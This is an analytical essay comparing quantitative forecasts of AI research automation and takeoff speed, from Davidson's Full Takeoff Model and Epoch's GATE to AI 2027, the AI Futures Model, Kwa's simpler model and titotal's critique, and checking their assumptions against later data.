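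The measured rate of software progress depends on which older model serves as the baseline, and this affects how to read the growth rates behind estimates of r. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same design, with computing power growing as it has in practice. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to simpler Transformers, because the design has the same twofold advantage over those at every size.

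### One history, two forecasts

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much a forecast can depend on whether better algorithms need more computing power to pay off. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they usually assume that capability C is the product of software and training compute,

C = A × T

and calculate A as C/T. As an extreme alternative, the appendix proposes

C = min(A, T) × T

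where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to take advantage of them.

For example, let A triple every year while T quadruples for five years and then stops growing.

| Year | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 248,832 | 248,832 |
| 6 | 729 | 1,024 | 746,496 | 746,496 |
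| 7 | 2,187 | 1,024 | 2.2 million | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 60 million | 1.05 million |

The equations agree exactly while computing power is growing and for a year after it stops. By year 10 they differ by a factor of almost 60, and under the second equation capability never rises again. They also diverge if automation suddenly improves the algorithms. A hundredfold jump in A in year 5 would raise capability a hundredfold under the first equation but only 4.2-fold under the second. No amount of data from the first five years could show which forecast is correct.

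The second equation also allows a more pessimistic reading of the past. If A has been larger than T all along, capability has been T². Anyone who assumed the first equation would calculate A as T²/T, which is T, and conclude that algorithms had been improving fourfold a year. In reality, better algorithms could not have raised capability without more computing power, so progress would end as soon as T stopped growing.

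Cunningham and colleagues respond to their own example by suggesting that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips and so had little reason to look for others. Economists call this directed technical change. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The dependence on scale would then result from what researchers chose to look for, rather than from a law about what they could find. Nobody has estimated how fast progress on algorithms for small training runs could be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

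### How far researchers can economise on chips

Better algorithms might also relieve the shortage by reducing the computing power that experiments need. Suppose that each doubling of A halves the requirement per experiment. The number of experiments then doubles along with the automated workforce, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and acceleration again requires only that λ exceed β. Whitfill and Wu exclude this effect in their frontier model because better algorithms also improve frontier AI systems, which raises the standard that experiments have to match. Whether a company on fixed hardware could avoid that rising standard is an open question. The experiments themselves would also have to benefit from the better algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues find that algorithms have improved much less at small scale. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, they put the gain over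 a decade at possibly only 20-fold.

Optimists often reply that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. The frontier model allows for this with a constant factor. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are as informative as full-scale ones, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a constant factor doesn't change σ, so the reply would work only if automated researchers kept getting better at extrapolating.

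One training recipe clearly failed to extrapolate to larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule for dividing computation between model size and data, and later work found that they had misjudged the split, partly because their models were small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the rule wastes little computation within the range Kaplan's team tested but more and more above it. But the Gundlach team's own experiments, which took three days on eight chips of an old type, were enough to show that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. A careful researcher may therefore be able to spot a scale-dependent improvement with little computation by measuring the slope of the scaling curve, though this is easier when the researcher already knows which design won.

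*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides more systematic evidence. It lists 36 improvements to pretraining, the first phase of training, used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power it took to develop each one. Among the improvements that needed substantial resources, the computing power required doubled every year. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the compute needed for these experiments grew roughly with its square root. This fits neither of Whitfill and Wu's models, in which the compute needed for experiments either does not depend on the size of the frontier or grows in proportion to it. The truth may lie between the two models, where Whitfill and Wu have no estimate of σ. Requirements may also have risen partly because researchers used whatever chips they had.

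Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments. The estimates of σ don't capture this, because they treat all researchers as equally good. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This suggests that AI may soon choose experiments better than people do, but a win rate doesn't measure how many experiments the better choices save. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a less encouraging test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each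 1% of extra speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and later models may do better.

The remaining reply is that much past progress would have been possible with limited computing. Half of the improvements on Barnett's list could have been made even if nobody had been allowed more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But those improvements may not account for half of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer alone, so the effect of a limit depends heavily on whether it would have blocked a few large discoveries. The researchers who made these improvements also did not work under such limits. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Barnett's list doesn't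 show whether they would have recognised the value of their inventions without larger models to test them on.

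## The Full Takeoff Model and its successors against later data

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 with his Open Philanthropy report. It simulates hardware research, spending on chips and automation across the economy, and it accounts for scarce computing power for experiments. The simulation starts well before AGI, so later data can already test some of its assumptions.

The model follows the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

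effective compute = software level × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's median guess is that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less, or 10³². The model interpolates between these two points, so each increase in effective compute lets AI automate more tasks. Some of those tasks are in software and hardware research, so that research speeds up and raises effective compute further.

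The benefit of partial automation depends on the tasks that people still have to do. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x). Davidson's best guess for the maximum multiplier, with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, is 1/(1−x)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating half of them by 2 to 8. The cube corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2/3 between tasks, so the tasks are complements.

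Davidson estimated the time from 20% to 100% in stages. A simple calculation with growing human investment and no automation gave eight years. Modelling the bottlenecks to that investment more carefully raised the estimate to twelve, and adding automation cut it to five. He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and got a median of about three years.

### Which numbers came from data

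| Parameter | Best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | 10³⁶ operations | Judgement, building on earlier comparisons with biology |
| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | 10,000-fold (10 to 10⁸) | Judgement, weakly informed by data |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 | Fit to historical data |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Fit to an assumed rate of progress and a "shaky" spending estimate |
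| Growth of software research spending | 25% a year | Forecast |
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years | Guess from chip revenues, factory building times and wartime munitions |
| Point at which investors "wake up" to AI | 6% of tasks automated | Judgement |

Davidson ranks the training requirement and the gap as the parameters that most affect the length of takeoff, followed by the penalty for many researchers working in parallel and then by software returns, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research spending. The first two are also among the parameters with the least data behind them. His summary of the work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a 25% chance that going from 20% to 100% takes less than a year. He would raise that to 40% if AGI needed about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶.

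His evidence supports several different estimates of the gap's size. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 10⁵. Data on human brains suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. He extrapolates this, "heroically" in his own word, to a gain of 120 points for a brain ten times larger, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times the training computation, so this argument gives a gap of 10². But the argument places all minds on a single scale, and AI might automate a fifth of human work through speed and memory while remaining far from able to do the rest.

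The software value rests partly on an assumption. In most measurements available in 2023, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson assumed 2.5 years for AGI, which he called conservative. A doubling every 2.5 years is growth of about 28% a year, so returns of 1.25 imply that research spending had been growing by about 22% a year. With the same spending growth and a doubling every year, the returns would have been about 3.

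### The 2023 values against later measurements

The table compares the Full Takeoff Model's assumptions for the years after investors "wake up" with figures from earlier sections and from *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model.

| Yearly growth | Full Takeoff Model | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power in the largest training run | 3.3× to 4.8× | 4× to 5× |
| Software research effort | 1.3× | 3× (partly assumed) |
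| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.4× | 3× to 10× |

The first row gives a range because the Open Philanthropy report describes one component, the share of the world's chips in the largest training run, in two incompatible ways. It gives the share's growth both as "~3X per year" and as a rate of 72%, which in the report's units is only about a doubling. Either version is close to what happened. The largest run Davidson mentions used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and *GATE* starts in 2025 from 5 × 10²⁵, which is about fourfold growth a year over two years. However, growth in the model reaches this speed only after the wake-up, and it is hard to say whether AI could readily automate 6% of tasks by then.

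The model badly underestimated algorithmic progress. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues put the gain at 3× a year, more than twice the model's 1.4×. This was barely a failure of foresight, because the study mostly covered years before the model came out. Davidson also knew of faster rates when he chose 1.4×, since his own summary cites estimates in which the efficiency of image recognition doubled every 10 or 16 months.

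With physical computing power growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and crosses the 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years, even if AI automates no research. At Ho's best guess of tenfold for algorithms, it takes 2.5 years. Davidson's simple calculation gave eight years. Both shorter estimates assume that companies can keep devoting a growing share of the world's chips to one training run.

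Forecasters who later built a rival model also concluded that computing and algorithms had both advanced faster than Davidson expected. They report that his model put AGI in 2040 with its original settings and gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data. Davidson's report gives central dates of 2043 and 2044. The 2040 date probably reflects an option that lets AI make up for less training by thinking longer, which brings the best guess forward by about five years. Adding the newer data therefore moved the predicted arrival of AGI about a decade earlier. This doesn't confirm the new date, because changing the inputs to match recent data calibrates the model rather than testing its forecast.

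### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

Much of the error in algorithmic progress disappears if research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. That is a continuous growth rate of 110%. Multiplying it by Davidson's returns of 1.25 gives 137%, or roughly a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency once cumulative effort is growing at the same rate as yearly effort. This is within the range of later estimates, so the data give no reason to reject his research equation. But they don't strongly support it, because the growth in effort is partly assumed and the value of 1.25 came from a rate of progress that was too low.

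Other discrepancies are harder to blame on the inputs. Davidson reported what his simulations typically looked like at various times before AI could do all cognitive tasks:

| Years before full automation | Software doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Estimates for recent years put software's doubling time at 3.6 to 7.6 months, a pace that this table shows less than two years before full automation. World output is growing at about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years, which would put full automation more than a decade away. Starting the model with faster software could explain the short software doubling time. But if AGI is then due around 2031, output should already be growing by more than 8% a year, according to the table. These medians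 come from the original settings, so the updated model might show a weaker effect.

Davidson had warned that his output figures were too high, because the model puts AI to work across the economy as soon as it is capable enough. Faster growth in the inputs makes this structural error worse. The error matters less for research inside AI companies, where he expected shorter delays in deployment. The model also omits data as an input, although Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that better data may account for most of the recent progress in software.

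The gap itself remains untested. Davidson thought that 10²⁷ operations of effective compute would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 10²⁸ effective operations. Checking whether he was right would require measuring the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, which he expected to be difficult in practice.

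### The year after AGI

None of these comparisons covers the interval between AGI and superintelligence. Davidson forecast that this interval would last less than a year, relying mainly on a separate argument that starts from a tenfold increase in research labour and a yearly doubling of software. He concluded that the next doubling would take a month or less, and thought it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating until AI's total output had grown by several powers of ten. Hardware might also be improving rapidly by then.

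His model had a doubling time of 2.5 years, not one year. The one-month estimate also depends on how well researchers work in parallel. The table shows how long the first doubling takes if research labour grows exactly tenfold.

| Doubling time before AGI | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (the model) | 3 months | 12 months |
| 1 year (the argument) | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 4.5 months (a later estimate) | 0.5 months | 1.8 months |

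The tenfold figure is deliberately cautious, because Davidson's assumptions imply enough computing power to run about ten trillion AGIs when the first one is trained. But he also noted that the forecast could fail if software improvements had become much harder to find by then, or if expensive experiments and training runs lasting several months held research back.

His remaining exception was that AGI might need so little training, under 10²⁸ operations, that companies wouldn't have enough chips to run many copies. This now looks less likely, since the largest training run had probably reached that level by 2025 without producing AGI. Later data therefore imply a shorter first doubling and weaken one objection, but they provide little evidence on whether the second doubling would be faster than the first.

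### GATE and the exponent on spending

Davidson mostly guessed how investment would grow. In *GATE*, an imaginary global planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner maximises the long-run value of consumption and, in the basic version, foresees the future perfectly. *GATE* keeps Davidson's idea of a gap in effective compute, and the share of tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

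Software improves according to the standard equation, with research spending I in place of researchers and S for the software level:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ)

Here φ (phi) has the role of β. The earlier calculation with *GATE*'s values used a λ of 0.4, which is the exponent on researchers that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish. The exponent on spending is lower, because research budgets partly go to higher salaries. *GATE* assumes that 1% more spending adds only 0.35% more research labour, so its λ is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. (One table in the paper gives the default as 0.0625 and 0.14 as the bottom of the range. The two seem to have changed places, because the paper's value for θ comes out right only with 0.14.)

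The value of φ, 0.32, is based on the exponent on researchers. This is consistent as long as people do the research, because the slowdown from harder problems doesn't depend on how the work is funded. But the returns to spending are then 0.14 / 0.32, or about 0.44, rather than the 1.25 the paper cites. To sustain the model's initial software growth of 70% a year, research spending would have to grow almost fivefold every year, whereas 75% more researchers each year would be enough.

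Full automation makes the choice between the two exponents important. Suppose better software lets a fixed stock of chips do proportionally more research. If this counts as extra labour, the acceleration exponent is 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, and nine doublings take the 33 months calculated earlier. If it counts as extra spending, the exponent is 0.14 − 0.32 = −0.18, progress slows, and the nine doublings take 70 months. The discount for salaries makes little sense when AI systems do the research, because adding more of them doesn't push up wages. The paper acknowledges that spending becomes a more natural measure as AI replaces people, but its default exponent still includes the discount.

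*GATE* doesn't contain this direct loop. Better software raises research effort only when the planner decides to spend more on research, for example because automation has made the world richer. The model also advances in one-year steps by default, which are too long to show the course of a takeoff that lasts a few months. Its median settings put AGI in 2034. People will be able to check that date, but a correct date would not validate what the model implies about the months afterwards.

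Unlike the bare standard equation, the model has a ceiling on software. As software approaches the ceiling, its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of doublings left. The paper gives two defaults for the ceiling, a 10,000-fold improvement over 2025 in one place and 100,000-fold in another, which allow about 13 and 17 doublings. After nine doublings, growth would be about a third of what it would be without a ceiling under the first default, and just under half under the second.

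The ceiling rests on little evidence. A theoretical minimum for training an image classifier suggests room for a 10¹⁰-fold improvement. Comparing the computation in 30 years of human life with Davidson's requirement for AGI gives 10¹². The paper also argues that another 10,000-fold gain seems likely because algorithms improved by about that much in the decade to 2024. It lets users choose a ceiling anywhere from 50 to 10⁸. At 50, fewer than six doublings would be left, so software alone could not produce even the nine-doubling takeoff in the earlier examples.

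### How far software could go

The ceiling is central to Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation, which draws its parameters at random. The simulation covers the period after AI takes over AI research, so it is much closer than the Full Takeoff Model to the interval between AGI and superintelligence, but no past period can be used to backtest the whole simulation.

A calculation with the standard equation shows how the initial speed-up from automation, the acceleration exponent and the limit on software interact. It assumes that software doubles every 4.5 months before automation, and that progress continues at full speed until software reaches a limit of 10⁴ or 10¹². The entries show the progress made in the first year after automation, measured in years of progress at the old speed.

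| Initial speed-up | Acceleration exponent | Limit of 10⁴ | Limit of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | −0.2 | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 10× | −0.2 | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 2× | 0.28 | 5.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 10× | 0.28 | 5.0 years | 15 years |

A large initial speed-up produces several years of progress in one year, even when each doubling takes longer than the last. With a positive exponent and a tenfold speed-up, software reaches either limit within three months, so the size of the explosion depends on the distance to the limit and hardly at all on the exponent.

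Davidson and Houlden had no historical series from which to estimate that distance. They started from the efficiency of the human brain, asked various people how much further software could improve, and had reviewers check the answers. When readers objected to the resulting range, one of the two agreed that the real uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. In the table, almost all of that extra weight would come from cases like the last row, which combine a large initial speed-up with a positive exponent.

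## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Its supporting forecasts included one of when AI would take over coding and one of how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence. The group has since replaced both with a new model, graded its own predictions for 2025 and changed its predicted dates several times. The largest date changes came from rethinking the model, though some came from new data.

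### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Davidson derived the length of takeoff from equations for the whole economy. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) instead divided takeoff into three steps and estimated each directly.

AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model start measuring before AGI, at the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the AI company's best coder but 30 times as fast. It must also need so little computing power that 5% of the company's total can run 30 copies for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all of AI research, including the choice of experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, on a logarithmic scale. Superintelligence requires a similar lead in every cognitive task, measured against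 the professionals in each field.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help or extra chips. They then guessed how many times faster software research would go with AI at each milestone.

| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5× to 25× | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
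| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

The speed-up rises exponentially as each step progresses. If humans alone would need H years and the speed-up goes from m₁ to m₂, then

calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

This gives 0.40 years for the first step, 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 = 0.30 years for the second, and 0.16 years for the third. The table has 0.3 for the first step because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time.

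Under the central guesses, research that would take humans 118 years takes about ten months. The full simulation gives a median of about a year, and its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The result depends heavily on the speed-up continuing to rise. If it stopped at 25×, the same research would take about five years.

### Where the guesses came from

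The 5× speed-up for a superhuman coder comes from multiplying guesses about smaller effects. For example, fast coding would let the company concentrate its chips on one project at a time (1.5× to 3×) and waste fewer experiments (1.2× to 2×). When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to the superhuman researcher, they got 417×, which felt too high to them.

They relied instead on two other methods, which gave 26× and 24×. One started from informal polls about how much researchers would slow down with less computing power. The other started from estimates by five current or former employees of AI companies of how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. These estimates ranged from about 1.5× to 20×. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for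 raising every researcher to the level of the best, which came from a survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 250× is based on the same survey.

The human times also depend on one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the company would have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI matched its median researcher, and that humans would need five more years to build a superhuman researcher. Those five years would multiply total research effort by 1.5. The next step is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so it requires multiplying the total by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years' worth to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

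If the first guess were ten years rather than five, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19. With the speed-ups unchanged, the last two steps would take almost two years rather than about five months. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted, put the second step at one year rather than 0.3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses imply returns to research of about 4, compared with Davidson's more recent estimate of 1.2. They argue that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, which misses abilities the old algorithms could never have reached. A chess champion who studied for billions of years would still lose to the best chess program. The argument is reasonable, but it replaces a measurable quantity with one that researchers mostly can't measure.

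The simulation treats the speed-ups as certain, so its very wide range reflects only uncertainty about how long humans would take. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### titotal's critique

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which was one possible result of a separate simulation described in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). One version of the simulation extends the trend in METR's time horizons, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the simulation and its code.

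Criticism focused mainly on a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the probability. It starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The forecasters allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%. All the doublings together take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

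titotal found the reasons for the curve weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models had waited longer for release, true progress was slower than the release dates suggest, which counts against acceleration. Lifland agreed to remove that argument. Another was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this, partly because there are far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

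The simulation also fitted the past badly. It assumed that AI was already speeding up research and would do so more and more. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that AI had made progress about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the gain at 3% to 30%. With the speed-ups included, the central version of the accelerating curve didn't match METR's earlier measurements. A second version of the forecast included a curve fitted to scores on a research engineering benchmark, but the code never used it. The forecasters had typed in their own dates, which Lifland described as informed by the fit.

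titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable constants. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Ord's distinction between equations with and without a singularity therefore matters in practice.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors and promised corrections. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their forecast was, unfortunately, the best in the world. They invited critics to build a better one. titotal declined and instead recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. This does not answer the forecasters' question. Someone choosing between plans still has to judge how likely a short takeoff is, even if the range of plausible estimates is very wide.

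Lifland had meanwhile added uncertainty to the 10% and delayed the start of the acceleration in many simulations. His own median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030. The critique covered only the path to the superhuman coder, not the three steps after it.

### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Model, which the group published at the end of December 2025, covers both periods with one set of equations. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then tracks research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments, and learning from the results.

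The model estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extending the time-horizon trend. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. The elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, close to one of the lower estimates from Whitfill and Wu's data, so adding coders eventually helps little without more chips. The research speedup from unlimited coding labour is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2× to about 200×.

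Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by taste, and it enters the standard equation with λ = 1. Suppose that experiments and training compute stay fixed and AI does all the research. If taste improves as the software level A to the power m, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(m−β)

Taste alone therefore produces acceleration only if m exceeds β. Lifland's central values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time. The uncertainty is large, and doublings get shorter in 38% of the new simulations.

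The length of takeoff depends strongly on m, which the group estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. That is weak evidence, because the time this took varied widely across chess, Go and other skills, and because humans did the research. The model also has to extrapolate research taste far beyond any human's. In the model, a top researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Extending that rule to nine standard deviations gives about 50 times the median, and nobody has evidence on whether this is right.

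With Lifland's parameters, the model's median time from automated coder to superintelligence is about five years, even though computing power keeps growing. The model gives a 26% chance of it taking less than a year. Lifland's own median forecast was two years, and Kokotajlo's was 1.5. Both used their judgement to shorten the model's estimate, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and because a company with abundant labour might shift to research that needs fewer chips. Testing the model's five-year median later would therefore not test the forecasts that people usually quote.

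The new model also moved the central date for a superhuman coder by as much as five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. Lifland broke the change down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values | 1 year |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Scarce computing power for experiments | 1 year |

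Only about 0.6 of these years came from time horizons growing more slowly than forecast. The largest share came from correcting mistakes in the part of the simulation that titotal had run backwards. The old version left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled research productivity, software would improve twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that inflated the speed-up from AI systems more capable than present ones but less capable than the superhuman coder. The group found more errors by re-examining its equations than it could have by waiting a few months for data.

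### One parameter and two decades

The new model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa built an alternative with eight, which METR published in February 2026 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He did so partly because a single parameter of the larger model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter, which titotal had complained about, determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the last.

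This parameter strongly affects the forecast time to an automated coder. Suppose that 15 doublings separate current AI from an automated coder and that the first takes 5.5 months, Lifland's central estimate at the time. The total is 3.6 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 6.9 years if all take equally long, and 14.6 years if each takes 10% longer. The parameter also affects takeoff indirectly, because a later automated coder arrives when computing power is growing more slowly. One user of the interactive version found that removing the acceleration lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four.

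Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons at all. Its central equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the software level, L the human workforce, C the computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026 and that software was improving fivefold a year.

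The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software at least a thousand times as efficient and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. The date depends most on β and on how quickly automation rises as AI improves. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation would take a 4- to 67-fold increase in effective compute. Because the model has only a few parameters, someone who disagrees with the forecast can see which ones to dispute much more easily than in a model with 33.

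Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. However, he took his parameter values largely from other models and from asking around, so the two forecasts share many guesses. Their agreement suggests that much of the larger model's extra detail makes little difference to the date, but it provides little independent evidence that the date is right.

The simplified model also leaves out takeoff. Kwa omitted research taste and describes his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of what happens afterwards. His choice of values rules out acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Since 1/(1−f) equals 1 plus a constant times (C × S)^v, where v is the speed of automation, the model's acceleration exponent with fixed staff and chips can't exceed αv − β. The largest value of αv in his ranges is about 0.23 and the smallest β is 0.3, so software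 progress would always slow down. Because this result follows from assumptions that Kwa deliberately made conservative, the model is not evidence against a fast takeoff.

Kwa thinks backtesting the simpler model probably isn't feasible either, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and automation is the main effect in the model. Overfitting usually means fitting noise in the data, but most of the larger model's parameters come from judgement and have no data to fit. The greater danger is that a forecaster with 33 adjustable parameters can get almost any date from defensible choices, without noticing which choice produced it.

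### Grading the predictions for 2025

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It scores each dated, numerical prediction by how fast progress went compared with the forecast, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Averaged over categories, progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

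| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecast for time horizons was either about right or clearly too fast, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace on the graph that the group had published with the scenario. titotal had pointed out that the forecasting code didn't produce that graph, and the group now says that the graph contained an error.

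The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up research. One of the forecasters explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the level of uplift, not of its growth. After METR's first trial of AI coding tools, they had lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. They called the grade arguably too harsh. The low score is still a problem for the scenario, because uplift is the only listed measure that directly drives its takeoff.

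The group also used the overall score to adjust the dates of the takeoff, which lasts through 2027 in the scenario. Dividing the time since April 2025 by 0.65 gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation stretches the takeoff from one year to about a year and a half because benchmarks and company valuations rose more slowly than expected in 2025. It assumes that everything in the scenario slows by the same factor. But the takeoff depends on the later speed-ups of 5× to 2,000× and on how much harder research gets, and the 2025 grades didn't measure either.

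Even a perfect score in 2025 would have provided little evidence about them. One can compare the original forecast's accelerating curve, with its 15-minute time horizon, with a curve whose doublings all take 4.5 months.

| Time since the start | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 36 months | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |
| 45 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

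After nine months the curves differ by less than a tenth, which would be within the error bars. A forecaster who expected no acceleration would have received almost the same grade for 2025. The grades are evidence against much slower forecasts, and they make the predicted arrival of an automated coder somewhat more or less credible, but they can't distinguish a one-year takeoff from a ten-year one.

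### Forecasts that change every few months

The forecasters' own median dates for the automation of coding have moved both ways:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| First model, 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 (automated coder) | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |

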